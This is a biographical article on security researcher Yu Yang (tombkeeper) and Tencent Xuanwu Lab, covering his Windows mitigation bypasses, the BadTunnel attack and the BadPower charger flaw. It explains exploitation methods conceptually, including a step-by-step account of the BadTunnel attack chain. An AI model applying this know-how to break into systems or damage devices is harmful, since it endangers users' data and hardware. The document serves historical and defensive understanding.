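# Yu Yang (TK, tombkeeper): security researcher and founder of Tencent Xuanwu Lab

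## Yu Yang's career from medical school to Tencent

Yu Yang (于旸), known online as tombkeeper, or TK for short, is a Chinese security researcher. He trained in medicine, worked for the security company NSFocus (绿盟科技), and in 2014 founded Xuanwu Lab (玄武实验室), a security research team at the internet company Tencent. He became known outside China for two pieces of work on Microsoft Windows. Microsoft paid him $100,000 in 2014 for a set of techniques for getting around Windows memory protections, and in 2016 he presented a Windows flaw called BadTunnel.

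Yu Yang is the Chinese order, with the family name first, and conference programmes reverse it to Yang Yu. MSPoweruser's *Microsoft Awards $100,000 To Security Researcher As Part Of Microsoft Bounty Programs* (2014) contains both forms, with "Yu Yang (@tombkeeper)" in Microsoft's award list and Yang Yu as the name on a tweet from the same account. The handle is the safer identifier because many other people share the romanised name, including some in computer science.

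A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone make it do what its owner did not permit. An exploit is a program or method that uses a vulnerability. Writing a working exploit can be much harder than finding the flaw. A known vulnerability usually gets a CVE number, which identifies it in a public catalogue and consists of a year and a serial number. For example, CVE-2020-9971 is a flaw in the process that launches and manages other programs on Macs and iPhones. Zhipeng Huo, a researcher at Tencent Xuanwu Lab, found that even an app inside Apple's tightest sandbox could use it to gain high privileges.

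A bug bounty is money that a company pays to outsiders who report flaws or attack techniques to it. Microsoft announced its first direct cash bounties in June 2013, in the blog post *Heart of Blue Gold*. The top payment, $100,000, was for "truly novel exploitation techniques" against the protections in its newest version of Windows. Yu had already been in the field for about a decade, during which researchers who reported Windows flaws to Microsoft could expect no cash from the company.

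### Medicine and the early hacker forums

Yu explained why he left medicine in *Bra Asks Tombkeeper*, an interview on the programmers' site DEV Community by Sam Ng, a Chinese internet entrepreneur who once managed a product centre at Tencent Cloud. When Ng said that a medical graduate would normally have become a doctor, Yu answered mainly that medical research takes extensive resources, while security research takes a computer. He also saw little difference between the two subjects. Both depend on diagnosis, he said, and vaccine developers work from the traits of a pathogen much as developers of security products work from the traits of an attack.

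The interview is undated but probably took place around the end of 2020, because Ng treats the quantum computer Jiuzhang, which Chinese physicists unveiled that December, as recent news. Yu was therefore looking back over at least fifteen years and talking to someone who had worked for the same company. Ng doesn't name the medical school or give the year of the degree. The remark about needing only a computer fits the period well, because China had very little else to offer aspiring security researchers at the time.

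China connected to the global internet through its universities in 1994. *Adam Kozy Testimony* (Kozy, 2022), a statement to a US congressional commission, dates home access to 1996 and the first patriotic hacking group, the Green Army, to 1997. The Register (2011), drawing on research by Moustafa Mahmoud, describes what looks like the same group, which began in 1997, had about 3,000 members at its peak, and broke up in 2000 after a quarrel over money ended in a lawsuit. According to a Wired account quoted in the newsletter *CTO at NCSC Summary*, students got online before the rest of the country, swapped programming and hacking tips on bulletin boards, and formed groups such as Xfocus, China Eagle Union and the Honker Union of China ("Honker" is a Chinese coinage for "red hacker").

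Eugenio Benincasa, who studies Chinese hacking at the Center for Security Studies at ETH Zurich, explains in RUSI's *The 40 'Red Hackers' Who Shaped China's Cyber Ecosystem* (2025) that the forums mattered because universities ran few security courses, and hacking competitions and bug bounties gained ground in China only in the early 2010s. So people taught themselves by trial and error, often on other people's live systems, believing that nobody can defend a computer without knowing how to attack one. Between 1998 and 2001, some groups also fought "cyber wars" against targets in the United States, Taiwan and Japan.

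There is little firm evidence of how much Yu took part in this. The Black Hat conference programme for his *Write Once, Pwn Anywhere* (2014) credits him with more than a decade of computer security research and work, which puts his start no later than mid-2004, a few years after the cyber wars had died down. The same biography lists earlier talks, without years, at CanSecWest in Canada, HITCon in Taiwan and XCon in Beijing. XCon is the conference of the Xfocus group (安全焦点) and has outlived most of the scene that produced it; securaize's *Xcon2024* covers a one-day edition in Beijing on 23 August 2024. Yu's documented tie to Xfocus is as a speaker at XCon, which does not show that he was a member, since conferences invite many outside speakers.

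Benincasa follows 40 influential figures of the early scene, whom he calls the Red 40, and writes that members of this group led Xuanwu Lab and another Tencent team, Keen Lab. He does not name Yu in that passage, but Yu founded and directed Xuanwu Lab, so he is probably the person meant. If so, Benincasa places him in the technical inner circle of a scene that had thousands of forum users. Benincasa also gives the names and handles of some of the 40 who he says went on to state-sponsored espionage, and Yu's are not among them.

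### NSFocus and the Olympic award

By the late 2000s the groups were breaking up. Leaders fell out, members graduated and needed an income, and in 2009 an amendment to China's criminal law made it an offence to break into systems or distribute hacking tools. Many of the better hackers had by then gone into business. NSFocus, one of the companies they started, dates from 2000, the year the 3,000-member group dissolved. NSFOCUS's *2025 APT Annual Landscape Report* (2026) lists headquarters in Beijing and Santa Clara, California, and more than 3,000 employees. Yu's move from self-taught research to a salaried job at a firm founded by former hackers was typical of his generation, though his medical degree was unusual.

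It is harder to establish when he joined NSFOCUS, because neither the Black Hat biography nor Ng's profile gives a starting date and the dated evidence comes from the very end of his time there. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Pays Another $100K Bug Bounty* describes him in February 2014 as a researcher with NSFOCUS Security Labs, the company's research arm. Neowin's *Microsoft awards another $100,000 bounty for finding a Windows 8.1 exploit* (2014) names the same employer and reproduces a tweet of 14 February in which Katie Moussouris, a senior security strategist at Microsoft, congratulates "Yu Yang (@tombkeeper)".

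Yu probably received one award while he was at NSFocus. Ng's profile lists an "Olympic Information Security Support Individual First-Class Award" from CNCERT/CC, China's national computer emergency response centre. Ng does not give a year, but it was almost certainly 2008, since Beijing did not host the Olympics again until 2022, more than a year after the interview. The title suggests that Yu helped protect computer networks during the Games. Ng does not say whether NSFocus sent him or what he did, which could have been anything from testing ticketing systems to standing by in case of an attack. The profile also lists an Outstanding Young Engineer Award, again without a year, from a body that Ng abbreviates as ISEFC.

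### The move to Tencent in 2014

Yu moved from NSFocus to Tencent in 2014. Microsoft's list still had him at NSFocus on 14 February. In March he presented his Windows research at CanSecWest, according to Unit 42's *How To Defend Against Advanced IE Exploitation*. By 7 August, when he spoke at Black Hat in Las Vegas, he was director of a security lab in Tencent's Mobile Internet Group. Conferences print their programmes ahead of time, so he probably moved in the spring or early summer.

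*Winning Streak*, an NSFOCUS press release of 4 February 2016, seems to contradict this. It celebrates two researchers on Microsoft's bounty list as the company's own, one of them Yu Yang with $100,000. NSFOCUS was most likely still counting his 2014 award, which was for the same sum and which Microsoft had listed under NSFocus. As his former employer, the company had a marketing reason to keep counting it. The release is poor evidence of where Yu worked in 2016, and Black Hat's programme lists him at Tencent both before and after it.

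The 2014 programme does not name the lab, but it was almost certainly Xuanwu Lab. *From Vegas to Chengdu* (Benincasa, 2024) dates Xuanwu Lab to the same year and calls it Tencent's first security research laboratory.

Tencent's reasons for wanting such a lab are poorly documented but can be inferred. The company runs WeChat, which people use for payments as well as chat, so a flaw in the app or in the phone it runs on can cost users money. The lab began in Tencent's mobile products division, and Benincasa describes its field as vulnerability research and web application security, especially on mobile platforms. The timing also fits. In a RUSI commentary, Benincasa treats 2013 as the turning point for the whole Chinese industry. Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, leaked documents on American surveillance that year, and investment in security then surged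 in China. Hiring Yu, who had just won Microsoft's top bounty, would also have been good publicity for a large internet company that wanted its own researchers in early 2014.

Yu's job was to build and run the team, and he seems to have continued doing research himself. He told Ng that most members had come straight from university and that their average age was under 30. He said he was the oldest member and still worked directly on the lab's projects. He estimated that about 60% of the lab's effort served Tencent's own business, which suggests that the company had hired him primarily to protect its products.

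Hiring from universities also avoided the awkward question of whether recruits had been "crackers", people who break into systems without permission. Deng Xin, director of Tencent's PC security product Guanjia, told the technology outlet TMTPost (2016) that anyone who had been a cracker would never meet its requirements, however skilled. Users of the forums in 2000 had made no such distinction. The rule is convenient for a company to state in public, but it would have been hard to apply strictly to people who learned the trade before 2009.

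Tencent soon added other labs. In 2015 it absorbed Keen Team, a Chinese group that had done well at Pwn2Own, a contest where entrants win cash for hacking up-to-date software in front of judges. In 2016 Tencent put its labs under a single umbrella organisation and set up Zhanlu Lab. At the time of Benincasa's 2024 study, Zhanlu's head was Yuan Renguang, a co-founder of Yu's former employer, NSFocus.

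Xuanwu Lab's record at Pwn2Own was modest at first. In 2016 its team tried to break Adobe Flash inside Microsoft's Edge browser and failed, while a Keen Lab team took the overall title. A year later Xuanwu's Team Ether was one of four Chinese teams that finished second to fifth. In 2018 Beijing barred Chinese teams from hacking competitions abroad. The lab did better at reporting flaws. Benincasa found that between 2017 and 2020 it sent Microsoft and Apple more zero-days, meaning vulnerabilities that the maker does not yet know about, than any other Tencent team. Tencent as a whole ranked second among Chinese companies in reports to American bounty programmes until at least 2020, and afterwards cut back what it sent to Google and Microsoft. Yu set up and directed the lab, but the number of flaws it reported doesn't show how many he found himself.

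### Advisory posts and present role

Ng's profile lists three advisory posts for Yu, whose formal training was in medicine. He sat on a committee that advises on teaching cyberspace security in higher education, and on a cybersecurity expert group under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which regulates the country's telecoms and internet companies. He also sat on the technical committee for the cryptography standards that Chinese products follow.

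The list dates from the interview, around the end of 2020, or earlier. In the same paragraph, Ng calls Yu the only Asian nominee for a research prize in the "ten-year history" of the Pwnie Awards, annual prizes that hackers give one another. Those awards began in 2007, so Ng seems to have reused wording from about 2017. Appointments like those on the list run for fixed terms, and Yu may since have left any of the three.

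Yu's title as founder of Tencent Xuanwu Lab is well established, but it is unconfirmed whether he still ran the lab in 2026. The last firmly dated source that gives his post is the Black Hat programme of 4 August 2016, which introduces the speaker of *BadTunnel* (2016) as the lab's director. In Ng's interview, which extends the record to about the end of 2020, Yu speaks for the lab and describes his own part in its work. A Yang Yu also co-wrote a paper with Yu Chen on smartphone fingerprint locks for the 2023 USENIX Security conference. Benincasa cites that paper when describing Xuanwu Lab, so this is very probably the founder, though co-authorship does not show that he was in charge. The lab published research on AI coding tools on 28 February 2026 and updated its news feed on 3 March, but its site credits individual researchers and does not name a director.

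## Bypassing Windows memory protections: the $100,000 Microsoft bounty of 2014

Yu bypassed two Windows protections, Data Execution Prevention (DEP) and address space layout randomisation (ASLR). Security engineers call such protections mitigations because they make a program's vulnerabilities harder to exploit without removing them. A technique that makes an exploit work despite them is a mitigation bypass.

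### What DEP and ASLR do

A program's memory holds code, which the processor runs, and data, such as text and pictures. DEP stops the processor from running anything in the data areas. ASLR loads code at addresses that an attacker cannot predict.

Suppose a browser keeps in memory the address of the routine it runs when the user closes a picture, and a bug lets a malicious web page overwrite that address. With no protections, the page only has to carry the attacker's instructions, disguised as a picture or a long piece of text, and change the address to point to them. DEP blocks this because it prevents instructions in data areas from running. But the attacker can still point the address to code that Windows or the browser loaded legitimately, which DEP allows to run. ASLR randomizes the location of that code, so the attacker no longer knows where it is, and a wrong guess usually crashes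 the browser.

Without ASLR, an attacker can get around DEP by reusing existing code at known addresses. Without DEP, an attacker can get around ASLR by filling memory with copies of the malicious instructions until a blind jump is likely to hit one.

By 2014 attackers had a standard way to get past DEP and ASLR. They first used a bug to read memory and find the address of one piece of loaded code, which let them work out the address of everything else in the same file. Then they used return-oriented programming (ROP), which strings together short fragments of legitimate code to do what the attacker wants. Often the chain only had to make Windows turn off DEP for the memory holding the attacker's own instructions. *The Beast is in Your Memory*, a 2014 conference abstract on InfoconDB, describes ROP as a technique "used in nearly every exploit today". ROP was laborious because the fragments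 differ between versions of a program, and defenders were already building tools to detect it.

### The 2013 bypass

Yu had already shown one way to avoid ROP at the CanSecWest conference in 2013. Microsoft's *Mitigating the LdrHotPatchRoutine DEP/ASLR bypass with MS13-063* (2013) explains how it worked. Every Windows process had a small region of memory at the same fixed address. On 64-bit versions before Windows 8, this region contained the addresses of several system functions. One of these functions, part of a feature for updating software while it runs, would load a code library from any location the caller supplied. An attacker who could redirect a single function call could therefore make Windows load a malicious library from a remote server. This bypassed ASLR because the region's address was fixed, and DEP because Windows itself loaded the library as code.

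Microsoft removed the addresses from that region in August 2013. The exploit company VUPEN had also found the weakness and used it in that year's Pwn2Own contest, and Microsoft's engineers had known of the risk while developing Windows 8, which was immune. Matt Miller and William Peteroy, who wrote the Microsoft post, called the bypass "a great example of a technique that could have qualified" for the company's new bounty, although the bounty covered only techniques that worked on the latest versions. Their comment gave Yu a fairly precise idea of what Microsoft would pay for, and six months later he won the top payment.

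### Changing a setting that the browser trusts

The best-known part of the later work is a technique Yu named "Vital Point Strike", after points on the human body where pressure can cripple or kill. He argued that memory also has small spots where a tiny change has huge effects.

In Internet Explorer, Yu targeted a setting called SafeMode. Scripts on a web page run under tight restrictions, so that a site cannot start programs or search a visitor's files. The same scripting language can do both when someone runs a script directly on a Windows desktop. In the slides of *Write Once, Pwn Anywhere*, Yu traced this difference to SafeMode, which the script engine checks before it lets a script use powerful Windows components. If an attacker uses a memory bug to change the setting, a web page's script can do whatever a desktop script can, which Yu called "God Mode".

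DEP doesn't stop this attack because the attacker doesn't need to inject machine code. The browser interprets a script, as it does on most web pages, but with a setting the attacker has changed. ASLR still hides that setting's location, so the attacker has to find it by reading memory. The main limit on the technique is that it requires a bug that lets the attacker read and write memory at will. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, stressed this requirement but also wrote that the method could bypass all existing mitigations. Internet Explorer had plenty of bugs that could lead to such access, and Yu listed nine from 2013 and early 2014. The script also stays inside the browser's sandbox, a separate barrier that limits what the browser process can access, unless the attacker has a way to escape it.

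Yu's second technique, "Interdimensional Execution", does run the attacker's own machine code. The script reads the tables in Windows program files, uses them to find the needed system functions, and passes those addresses to the machine code. Yu described the technique as "a little bit like ROP, but totally not ROP". The exploit doesn't depend on a fixed address or on code fragments from one particular version, which explains the title of the talk.

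According to the Black Hat abstract, the talk would present two new DEP bypasses and two new ASLR bypasses. Yu claimed that Vital Point Strike worked on Windows XP through 8.1 and Internet Explorer 6 through 11. The slides explain the methods but contain no table of test results. Internet Explorer 11 was the hard case because its newer script engine checks SafeMode for tampering and shuts the browser down if it finds any. Yu listed bypassing that check among the "puzzles" he said he lacked time to explain.

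### The award and the question of novelty

Microsoft posted the award on its honour roll in February 2014. According to Threatpost, it covered three bypass variants and was the programme's second $100,000 payment. It brought total payouts since the previous June to a little over $253,000.

In Microsoft's *Bounty Evolution*, Katie Moussouris compared mitigations to a shield and individual bugs to arrows. A way around the shield is worth more to Microsoft than one arrow because engineers can use it to defend against a whole class of attacks. SC Magazine's *Bounty for Windows mitigation bypass earns researcher $100K* lists seven entry requirements that followed from this. A technique had to work reliably with more than one memory bug, without far-fetched conditions, against a high-risk program such as a browser. It also had to apply to user mode (ordinary applications rather than the core of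 the operating system), beat the latest version of a Microsoft product, and be novel.

Accounts differ on how novel Yu's entry was. The honour roll lists it as "Mitigation Bypass variants", and a Microsoft spokesperson told Threatpost that the company had learned something new but that the work "was built upon known mitigation bypass techniques". In the abstract, Yu calls the techniques new and "fairly different from traditional exploit technique".

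The first winner's account supports Microsoft's wording. James Forshaw, a British researcher, received his $100,000 in October 2013, and Pwnie Awards' *The 2014 Pwnie Nominee For Most Innovative Research* (2014) describes his technique as a way to exploit memory corruption when an attacker can write only the number zero. Forshaw published the details in July 2014, in a post that Nytro (2014) copied to a forum as *Bypassing Windows 8.1 Mitigations using Unsafe COM Objects*. COM objects are Windows components that scripts can call. Forshaw said he was publishing partly because other researchers had "basically come up with variants of the same technique", some of them with public code. He was very probably thinking of Yu's work or of reconstructions of it. Microsoft's *Congratulations to James Forshaw Recipient of Our First $100,000 Bounty* (2013) mentions that one of its own engineers, Thomas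 Garnier, had also found a variant of the same class. Academic researchers had demonstrated the general idea of corrupting security-critical data without changing the code on server software by 2005.

Others had already discovered that attackers could use a program's trusted data against it, and someone had probably targeted this part of Internet Explorer before Yu. But Microsoft paid Yu the maximum under rules that required novelty, which is good evidence that its judges saw a substantial advance. It is harder to say what the advance was, because Microsoft never published the three variants, and they don't clearly correspond to the four bypasses in the Black Hat abstract.

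### The redacted slides

The slides for the March 2014 CanSecWest talk, *ROPs are for the 99%* (Yu, 2014), date Yu's start at NSFocus to 2002. In them, Yu jokes about the redaction by moving from "my original presentation plan" to "After negotiation with Microsoft…" and then to what Yu was allowed to present. The permitted version still covered Interdimensional Execution in detail but reduced Vital Point Strike to a short description, which strongly hinted that overwriting as little as one byte could put a browser into "GOD MODE".

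Yuki Chen, another Chinese researcher, worked out an answer from the hint and posted code for it, called ExpLib2. Unit 42 reported that Chen soon took the code down, but a copy stayed in use in Metasploit, a toolkit of ready-made attacks that both security testers and criminals use. On 7 April, Wei Chen and Juan Vazquez (2014) published *"Hack Away at the Unessential" with ExpLib2 in Metasploit*, a long technical explanation for the toolkit's users, saying they hoped to spark more interest in it. Microsoft's agreement with Yu therefore protected the central idea for a few weeks at most.

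Yuki Chen's ExpLib2 could not break into a browser by itself. Its user had to supply a separate memory bug, and in the Metasploit demonstration the tester imitated one by hand. But ExpLib2 did work on Internet Explorer 11, where it left the guarded setting alone and replaced the component that grants the script engine permission. This makes Yu's claim about version 11 more believable, because someone else had shown that guarding the setting was not enough.

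Yu then posted his own code, which used similar methods. Unit 42 took this as proof that Yuki Chen's method was exactly the one that had won the award. "Exactly" may be too strong, because the two could have bypassed the guard in Internet Explorer 11 in different ways, but both were clearly attacking the same decision in the same script engine. Softpedia's *Advanced exploit techniques open the door to new attack methods* (2014) reports an analysis by Zhenhua Liu of the security company Fortinet, which drew on Yu, Yuki Chen and a third Chinese researcher, Yuange, who claimed to have found the technique several years earlier.

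By the time Yu spoke about SafeMode openly at Black Hat in August, much of the secret was already out.

### Defences and later attacks

Unit 42 responded with three detection signatures for its employer's products and a check inside its malware-analysis system. Many exploits of the period gained control of memory by falsifying the recorded length of a list, so the check compared recorded lengths with the memory the browser had actually set aside. Unit 42 knew of no real attacks using the SafeMode technique at that point. It had a product to sell, but the approach was sensible because it targeted the step before God Mode.

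Microsoft also worked on that earlier step, adding two protections to Internet Explorer in the summer of 2014 against use-after-free bugs, in which a program keeps using memory after releasing it. All three real exploits that Unit 42 examined began with such a bug. Microsoft may have planned the protections without Yu's work in mind. By October, three researchers at HP's Zero Day Initiative had developed attacks against both, Threatpost reported.

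Attackers continued to target the browser's trusted settings. In 2016 attackers in South Korea exploited CVE-2016-0189, a flaw that let them switch off the safe mode of VBScript, the browser's other scripting language. They did not need to bypass DEP or ASLR, as Anubhav and Sardiwal (2017) note in *The journey and evolution of God Mode in 2016*. Microsoft fixed the flaw that May. It then became one of the year's most popular flaws in exploit kits, the packages criminals use to attack visitors to websites, according to Martijn Grooten (2017), who introduced the paper for the security publication Virus Bulletin. Nobody has shown that these attackers learned the idea from Yu, and they could have learned it from the many public explanations available by then. But the attacks support Microsoft's reason for paying so much, which was that a technique can remain useful after many individual bugs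 have been fixed.

### The Pwnie nomination and the number of winners

Yu was nominated for a Pwnie Award for "Exceptions in Exceptions", not for the bounty work. The nomination is listed in Pwnie Awards' *The 2016 Pwnie Nominee For Most Innovative Research* (2016). "Exceptions in Exceptions" abused special cases in how Windows handles errors to let an attacker write to memory marked unwritable and run code in memory marked non-executable. The Pwnie Awards nominee list for 2014 includes Forshaw's technique under Most Innovative Research but not Yu's.

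The 2016 date fits Sam Ng's remark that Yu was the only Asian nominee for a research prize. Taken literally, the remark is wrong, because three Israeli cryptographers, Daniel Genkin, Adi Shamir and Eran Tromer, won in the same category in 2014 for extracting encryption keys from the sounds a computer makes. Ng may have meant East Asian.

More than three people have won the Mitigation Bypass bounty, so the claim that Yu was one of only three winners in the world is out of date at best. The number may have come from counting Forshaw, Yu and Yunhai Zhang, a colleague from NSFocus who also won in 2014, according to the speaker biography at Black Hat. The three HP researchers then shared $125,000 from this bounty and a related one for defensive ideas. HITB's *Bypassing Memory Mitigations Using Data-Only Exploitation Techniques (Part II)* describes a later winning technique that again changed data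 instead of code, this time in Windows 10's Edge browser. By June 2018 the programme had paid out more than $1,000,000, according to Microsoft (2018). Each bypass earned at most $100,000, so there were at least eleven payments, though one person could win more than once.

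## BadTunnel and BadPower: design flaws in Windows and in fast chargers

Yu's 2014 techniques were useful only to an attacker who already had a memory bug. BadTunnel, which he reported to Microsoft in January 2016, combined several Windows networking features that each worked as designed, so it did not depend on a coding error. It gave an attacker elsewhere on the internet control of a victim's web traffic. In 2020 Xuanwu Lab described BadPower, a comparable problem in fast chargers. Outsiders could rewrite a charger's software through the same port that carries power.

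In an interview for Dark Reading's *Windows 'BadTunnel' Attack Hijacks Network Traffic*, Yu said the idea came to him on a flight in 2015, when he was bored and started imagining security problems. He began testing after the trip and found that Windows was vulnerable. Microsoft released a fix on 14 June 2016, and Yu explained the flaw at Black Hat in Las Vegas on 4 August.

### Finding names and proxies on a local network

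NetBIOS, which dates from 1983, lets computers on a local network find each other by name. In an example from Tencent Xuanwu Lab (2016), someone opens a shared folder on a machine called Tencent, and Windows sends a query for that name to every machine on the network. Any machine can reply, and Windows connects to whatever address the reply contains, so an attacker's machine can pose as any other. Engineers had long accepted this because they assumed the machines on a local network were trustworthy.

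Web Proxy Auto-Discovery (WPAD) can use the same kind of lookup. A proxy is a machine that passes web traffic between users and the internet, often so that a company can filter it. To save people from entering the proxy's address by hand, Windows looks for a machine named WPAD and downloads a short script from it that specifies which proxy to use. Fratric, Dullien and colleagues (2017) of Google's Project Zero security team noted that other operating systems support WPAD but leave it off by default.

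Anyone on the victim's own network could abuse this by claiming the name WPAD. Yu told Dark Reading that this was not new. H. D. Moore and Valsmith had presented research on it at Black Hat in 2007, and the Flame espionage malware had used a similar method. Yu's contribution was to do it from outside the network.

### From an outside link to a false proxy

An outsider faced three obstacles. The victim's firewall would discard unexpected messages, Windows would reject any reply without the right identifying number, and the attacker couldn't see when the victim's computer was looking up a name. BadTunnel got past them as follows:

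1. The victim opens a web page or an Office document that contains a link to a file at the attacker's address. Viewing a shortcut whose icon is supposedly stored at that address has the same effect.
2. Windows treats the address as a shared folder and tries to open it. When the attempt fails, Windows sends a NetBIOS diagnostic query to the address. The query travels over UDP, a way of sending separate messages without first opening a connection, and it uses port 137 at both ends. (A port is a number that shows which service a message is for.)
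3. The firewall lets the query out and then admits replies from the same address and port. So does the router that translates between local and internet addresses. Because UDP has no connections, neither device can distinguish a reply to this query from any other NetBIOS message.
4. The query contains an identifying number, which Windows increases by one each time. Diagnostic queries and name lookups share one counter, so the attacker can predict the number of the next lookup.
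5. The same page or document makes Windows look up the name WPAD. Windows sends this query only to the local network, but the attacker knows roughly when it goes out and what its number will be, and sends a forged reply through the opening in the firewall. Windows accepts the reply, downloads the proxy script from the attacker's machine, and sends its web traffic through the attacker's proxy.

Yu named the flaw after the two-way path through the firewall. Windows kept the false address for ten minutes, and the downloaded script remained after a restart, at least on Windows 7. An attacker who controlled the traffic could also use it to repeat the process.

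The lab listed nine design choices that the attack depended on, and most of them look reasonable on their own. Predictable query numbers would be a serious weakness in DNS, the internet's main naming system, where random numbers help keep strangers from forging replies. On a local network, random numbers would have added little protection, since every machine receives the query and can read its number. Windows accepted name replies from outside the local network because some companies' networks need that to work.

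The attack failed wherever a firewall blocked port 137 altogether, and the lab recommended this block to companies that couldn't install Microsoft's fix immediately. It also failed on Macs, which the lab reported under the heading "A Little Disappointment". Macs support NetBIOS and let users switch on WPAD, but Apple's version of NetBIOS differs in its details.

### Affected versions and Microsoft's fix

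The flaw is catalogued as CVE-2016-3213. Microsoft's (2016) security bulletin MS16-077 covers every version of Windows the company still supported, from Vista to Windows 10. In his Black Hat slides, Yu wrote that the flaw went back to Windows 95. The bulletin leaves out unsupported versions, so it can't be used to check his claim.

Tom's Guide's *'BadTunnel' Flaw Threatens All Versions of Windows* reports that Yu demonstrated the attack on stage with two Windows XP computers. Windows 95 was plausibly vulnerable too, because it could already run NetBIOS over internet protocols. But WPAD only arrived with Internet Explorer 5 in 1999, so the proxy attack would have needed a browser newer than Windows 95.

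According to Microsoft's support article *MS16-077* (2016), the update stopped Windows from using NetBIOS to look for WPAD and from responding to NetBIOS name requests that came from outside the local subnet. Windows also stopped automatically sending a user's company login credentials to a server that required them before providing a proxy script. Yu's slides add that Windows no longer sent the diagnostic query after failing to open a shared folder, so the opening in the firewall never appeared.

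Users also needed that month's Internet Explorer update, MS16-063, for full protection. The fix caused problems for some companies because features that relied on NetBIOS, including an older form of file sharing, stopped working beyond the local subnet unless an administrator restored the old behaviour. Windows XP got no fix, so its users had to turn off NetBIOS over TCP/IP themselves.

### Credit and reward

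In its acknowledgements, Microsoft credits CVE-2016-3213 to Yu and to Moritz Jodeit of the German company Blue Frost Security. It credits Yu alone with CVE-2016-3299, a related flaw in how Windows checked NetBIOS replies, which Microsoft added to the bulletin that August. Microsoft also names other Xuanwu Lab researchers, such as Ke Liu and Kai Song, beside the flaws they reported, so BadTunnel was very probably Yu's own work and not a team result published under the director's name.

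Yu received $50,000 for the report, according to Meyer's Fortune article *Microsoft Just Closed a Security Gap That Affected Windows for Decades* (2016). *Microsoft paid out two huge bounties for the same bug* (l33tdawg, 2016) gives the same figure and adds that Jodeit received $100,000. Microsoft's bulletin and acknowledgements list no amounts, so the $50,000 figure depends on press reports. It is consistent with Yu's claim in his slides that he had made the most money from Microsoft's bounty programmes. With the 2014 award, his total would have been $150,000.

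Jodeit earned more because he used the bug to get around Microsoft's newer defences and won the Mitigation Bypass bounty. He probably bypassed the browser sandbox. Yu noted in his slides that if a false proxy script made Internet Explorer connect to a site directly, the browser would open that site outside its sandbox. Microsoft also credited Jodeit that month with finding a memory bug in Internet Explorer's script engine, so he may well have combined the two bugs into a complete exploit.

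### How wide the impact was

Yu told Dark Reading that BadTunnel had "probably the widest impact in the history of Windows". The claim is reasonable if it refers to the number of versions affected and the number of ways to attack them. Few flaws have probably worked on two decades of Windows releases, and an attacker could trigger this one through browsers, Office documents, USB sticks and even some web servers.

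The claim is weaker if it refers to what an attacker could do, mainly because of encryption. A proxy can read and alter pages sent over plain HTTP. With encrypted HTTPS pages, it can normally see which site the user visits but not the contents, and the browser shows a certificate warning if the proxy substitutes its own page. The lab's write-up doesn't discuss this. Much of the web was still unencrypted in 2016, so an attacker could have read a lot of traffic. But faking a Facebook login page, the example in Tom's Guide, would have been harder than it sounds, because Facebook had encrypted its pages by default since 2013.

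An attacker needed a further step to run malicious programs on the victim's computer. The lab suggested using Evilgrade, a tool that supplies fake updates to programs that don't properly check where updates come from. Windows Update checks digital signatures, so Flame's creators had needed a forged Microsoft certificate to get past it.

In December 2017 Fratric and colleagues wrote that, as far as they knew, they were the first to demonstrate a WPAD attack that completely compromised the user's machine. They attacked the Windows component that runs the proxy script, so they did not need an insecure updater. Flame is arguably an earlier example, but their statement suggests that Yu's route to full control was better known as a possibility than as a demonstrated attack.

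There is no documented case of criminals or spies using BadTunnel. Microsoft rated the flaw "Important", one level below its highest rating, and recorded no exploitation. Yu also said he knew of no attacks. Vumetric's *CVE-2016-3213*, a page of technical data on the flaw, describes a BadTunnel module for the Metasploit toolkit, so attackers did later have a ready-made tool. The page also contains a marker for exploitation by malware, but the marker belongs to a scan for the whole MS16-063 update, which fixed many Internet Explorer flaws. The scan for MS16-077 does not have it.

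The Conficker worm began spreading in 2008 through a Windows flaw that required no click, and it infected millions of computers. It did far more damage than BadTunnel, though BadTunnel may have had a wider potential reach.

### BadPower and the charger's firmware

A USB charger normally supplies 5 volts. A phone or laptop that supports fast charging exchanges messages with the charger over the cable to set a higher voltage, which can be as much as 20 volts. TechRadar's *This dangerous quick-charge vulnerability could burn your phone* explains that a chip in the charger manages the power and runs its own firmware (software stored in the device). A phone without fast charging should stay at 5 volts, according to MobileSyrup. Its safety therefore depends on the charger still running the manufacturer's firmware.

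Some manufacturers had left a way to read and rewrite that firmware through the charging port. The lab found that some chargers checked poorly, or not at all, whether a change was authorised, and that others had memory bugs in the code that handles the messages. An attacker could use these weaknesses to install firmware that sends 20 volts to a device built for 5.

Hackaday's *BadPower Vulnerability In Fast Chargers Might Make Phones Halt And Catch Fire* describes the lab's demonstration, in which a tampered charger supplied 5 volts for a few seconds and then nearly 20. The researchers connected it to two illuminated magnifying glasses. A chip in one smoked, and chips in the other emitted sparks.

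Some coverage made stronger claims than Tencent Xuanwu Lab did. Halfacree, in *"BadPower" Attack Leverages High-Speed USB Charging to Damage Devices, Start Fires*, described proven damage "through to the point of fire". The lab wrote in its own summary that excess voltage could burn out components and might create a hazard in the surroundings.

SC Magazine reported that the lab tested 35 of the roughly 234 fast-charging products on the market and found at least 18 of them, from eight brands, vulnerable. An attacker could reprogram 11 of the 18 from an ordinary device such as a phone or laptop. In principle, malware on a phone could sabotage a charger during normal use, and the charger could later damage someone else's device.

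About half of the 35 tested products failed, but it is unclear how the lab chose them, so the result may not hold for fast chargers in general. The same uncertainty affects the lab's estimate of the total, which CnTechPost's *Tencent reveals major quick-charge vulnerability affecting hundreds of millions of devices* (2020) repeats in its title. The mechanism is simple and the demonstration makes it believable, but the lab is the only source for the failure rate. Hackaday noted that the lab had published neither a list of models nor enough information for others to verify the research, perhaps because manufacturers needed more time.

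### What makers and the authorities did

The lab submitted its findings to the China National Vulnerability Database (CNVD) on 27 March 2020 and went public on 16 July. It also notified manufacturers and worked with them on fixes. Aamir reported in *Newly discovered flaw in fast chargers* that the researchers hoped the industry would adopt better security standards. The coverage mentions no official step other than the CNVD entry, and no recall.

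A firmware update would fix most cases, but reports differ on whether owners could get one. CnTechPost reported that nearly 60% of fast-charging chips could take new firmware over USB, while MobileSyrup wrote that affected models could not be updated. MobileSyrup can't be right about every model, because an attacker rewrites a charger's firmware through the same port an update would use. Its claim may have been close to the truth in practice, though, since a typical charger has no screen or internet connection and few people would think to update one.

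According to SoS-VO's *BadPower*, the lab advised makers to prevent unauthorised changes to firmware and advised users not to share their fast chargers and power banks.

Yu told Ng that the BadPower research began with his own preliminary work. By his account, the team later reported that it wasn't succeeding, and he replied that it already had and only needed to adjust its technical approach. He didn't say what the team had achieved by then. Some members had no hardware experience before they joined the lab, which may be why they misjudged their result. Nobody else has confirmed Yu's account, and the lab published BadPower under its own name.

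### Later device and network research

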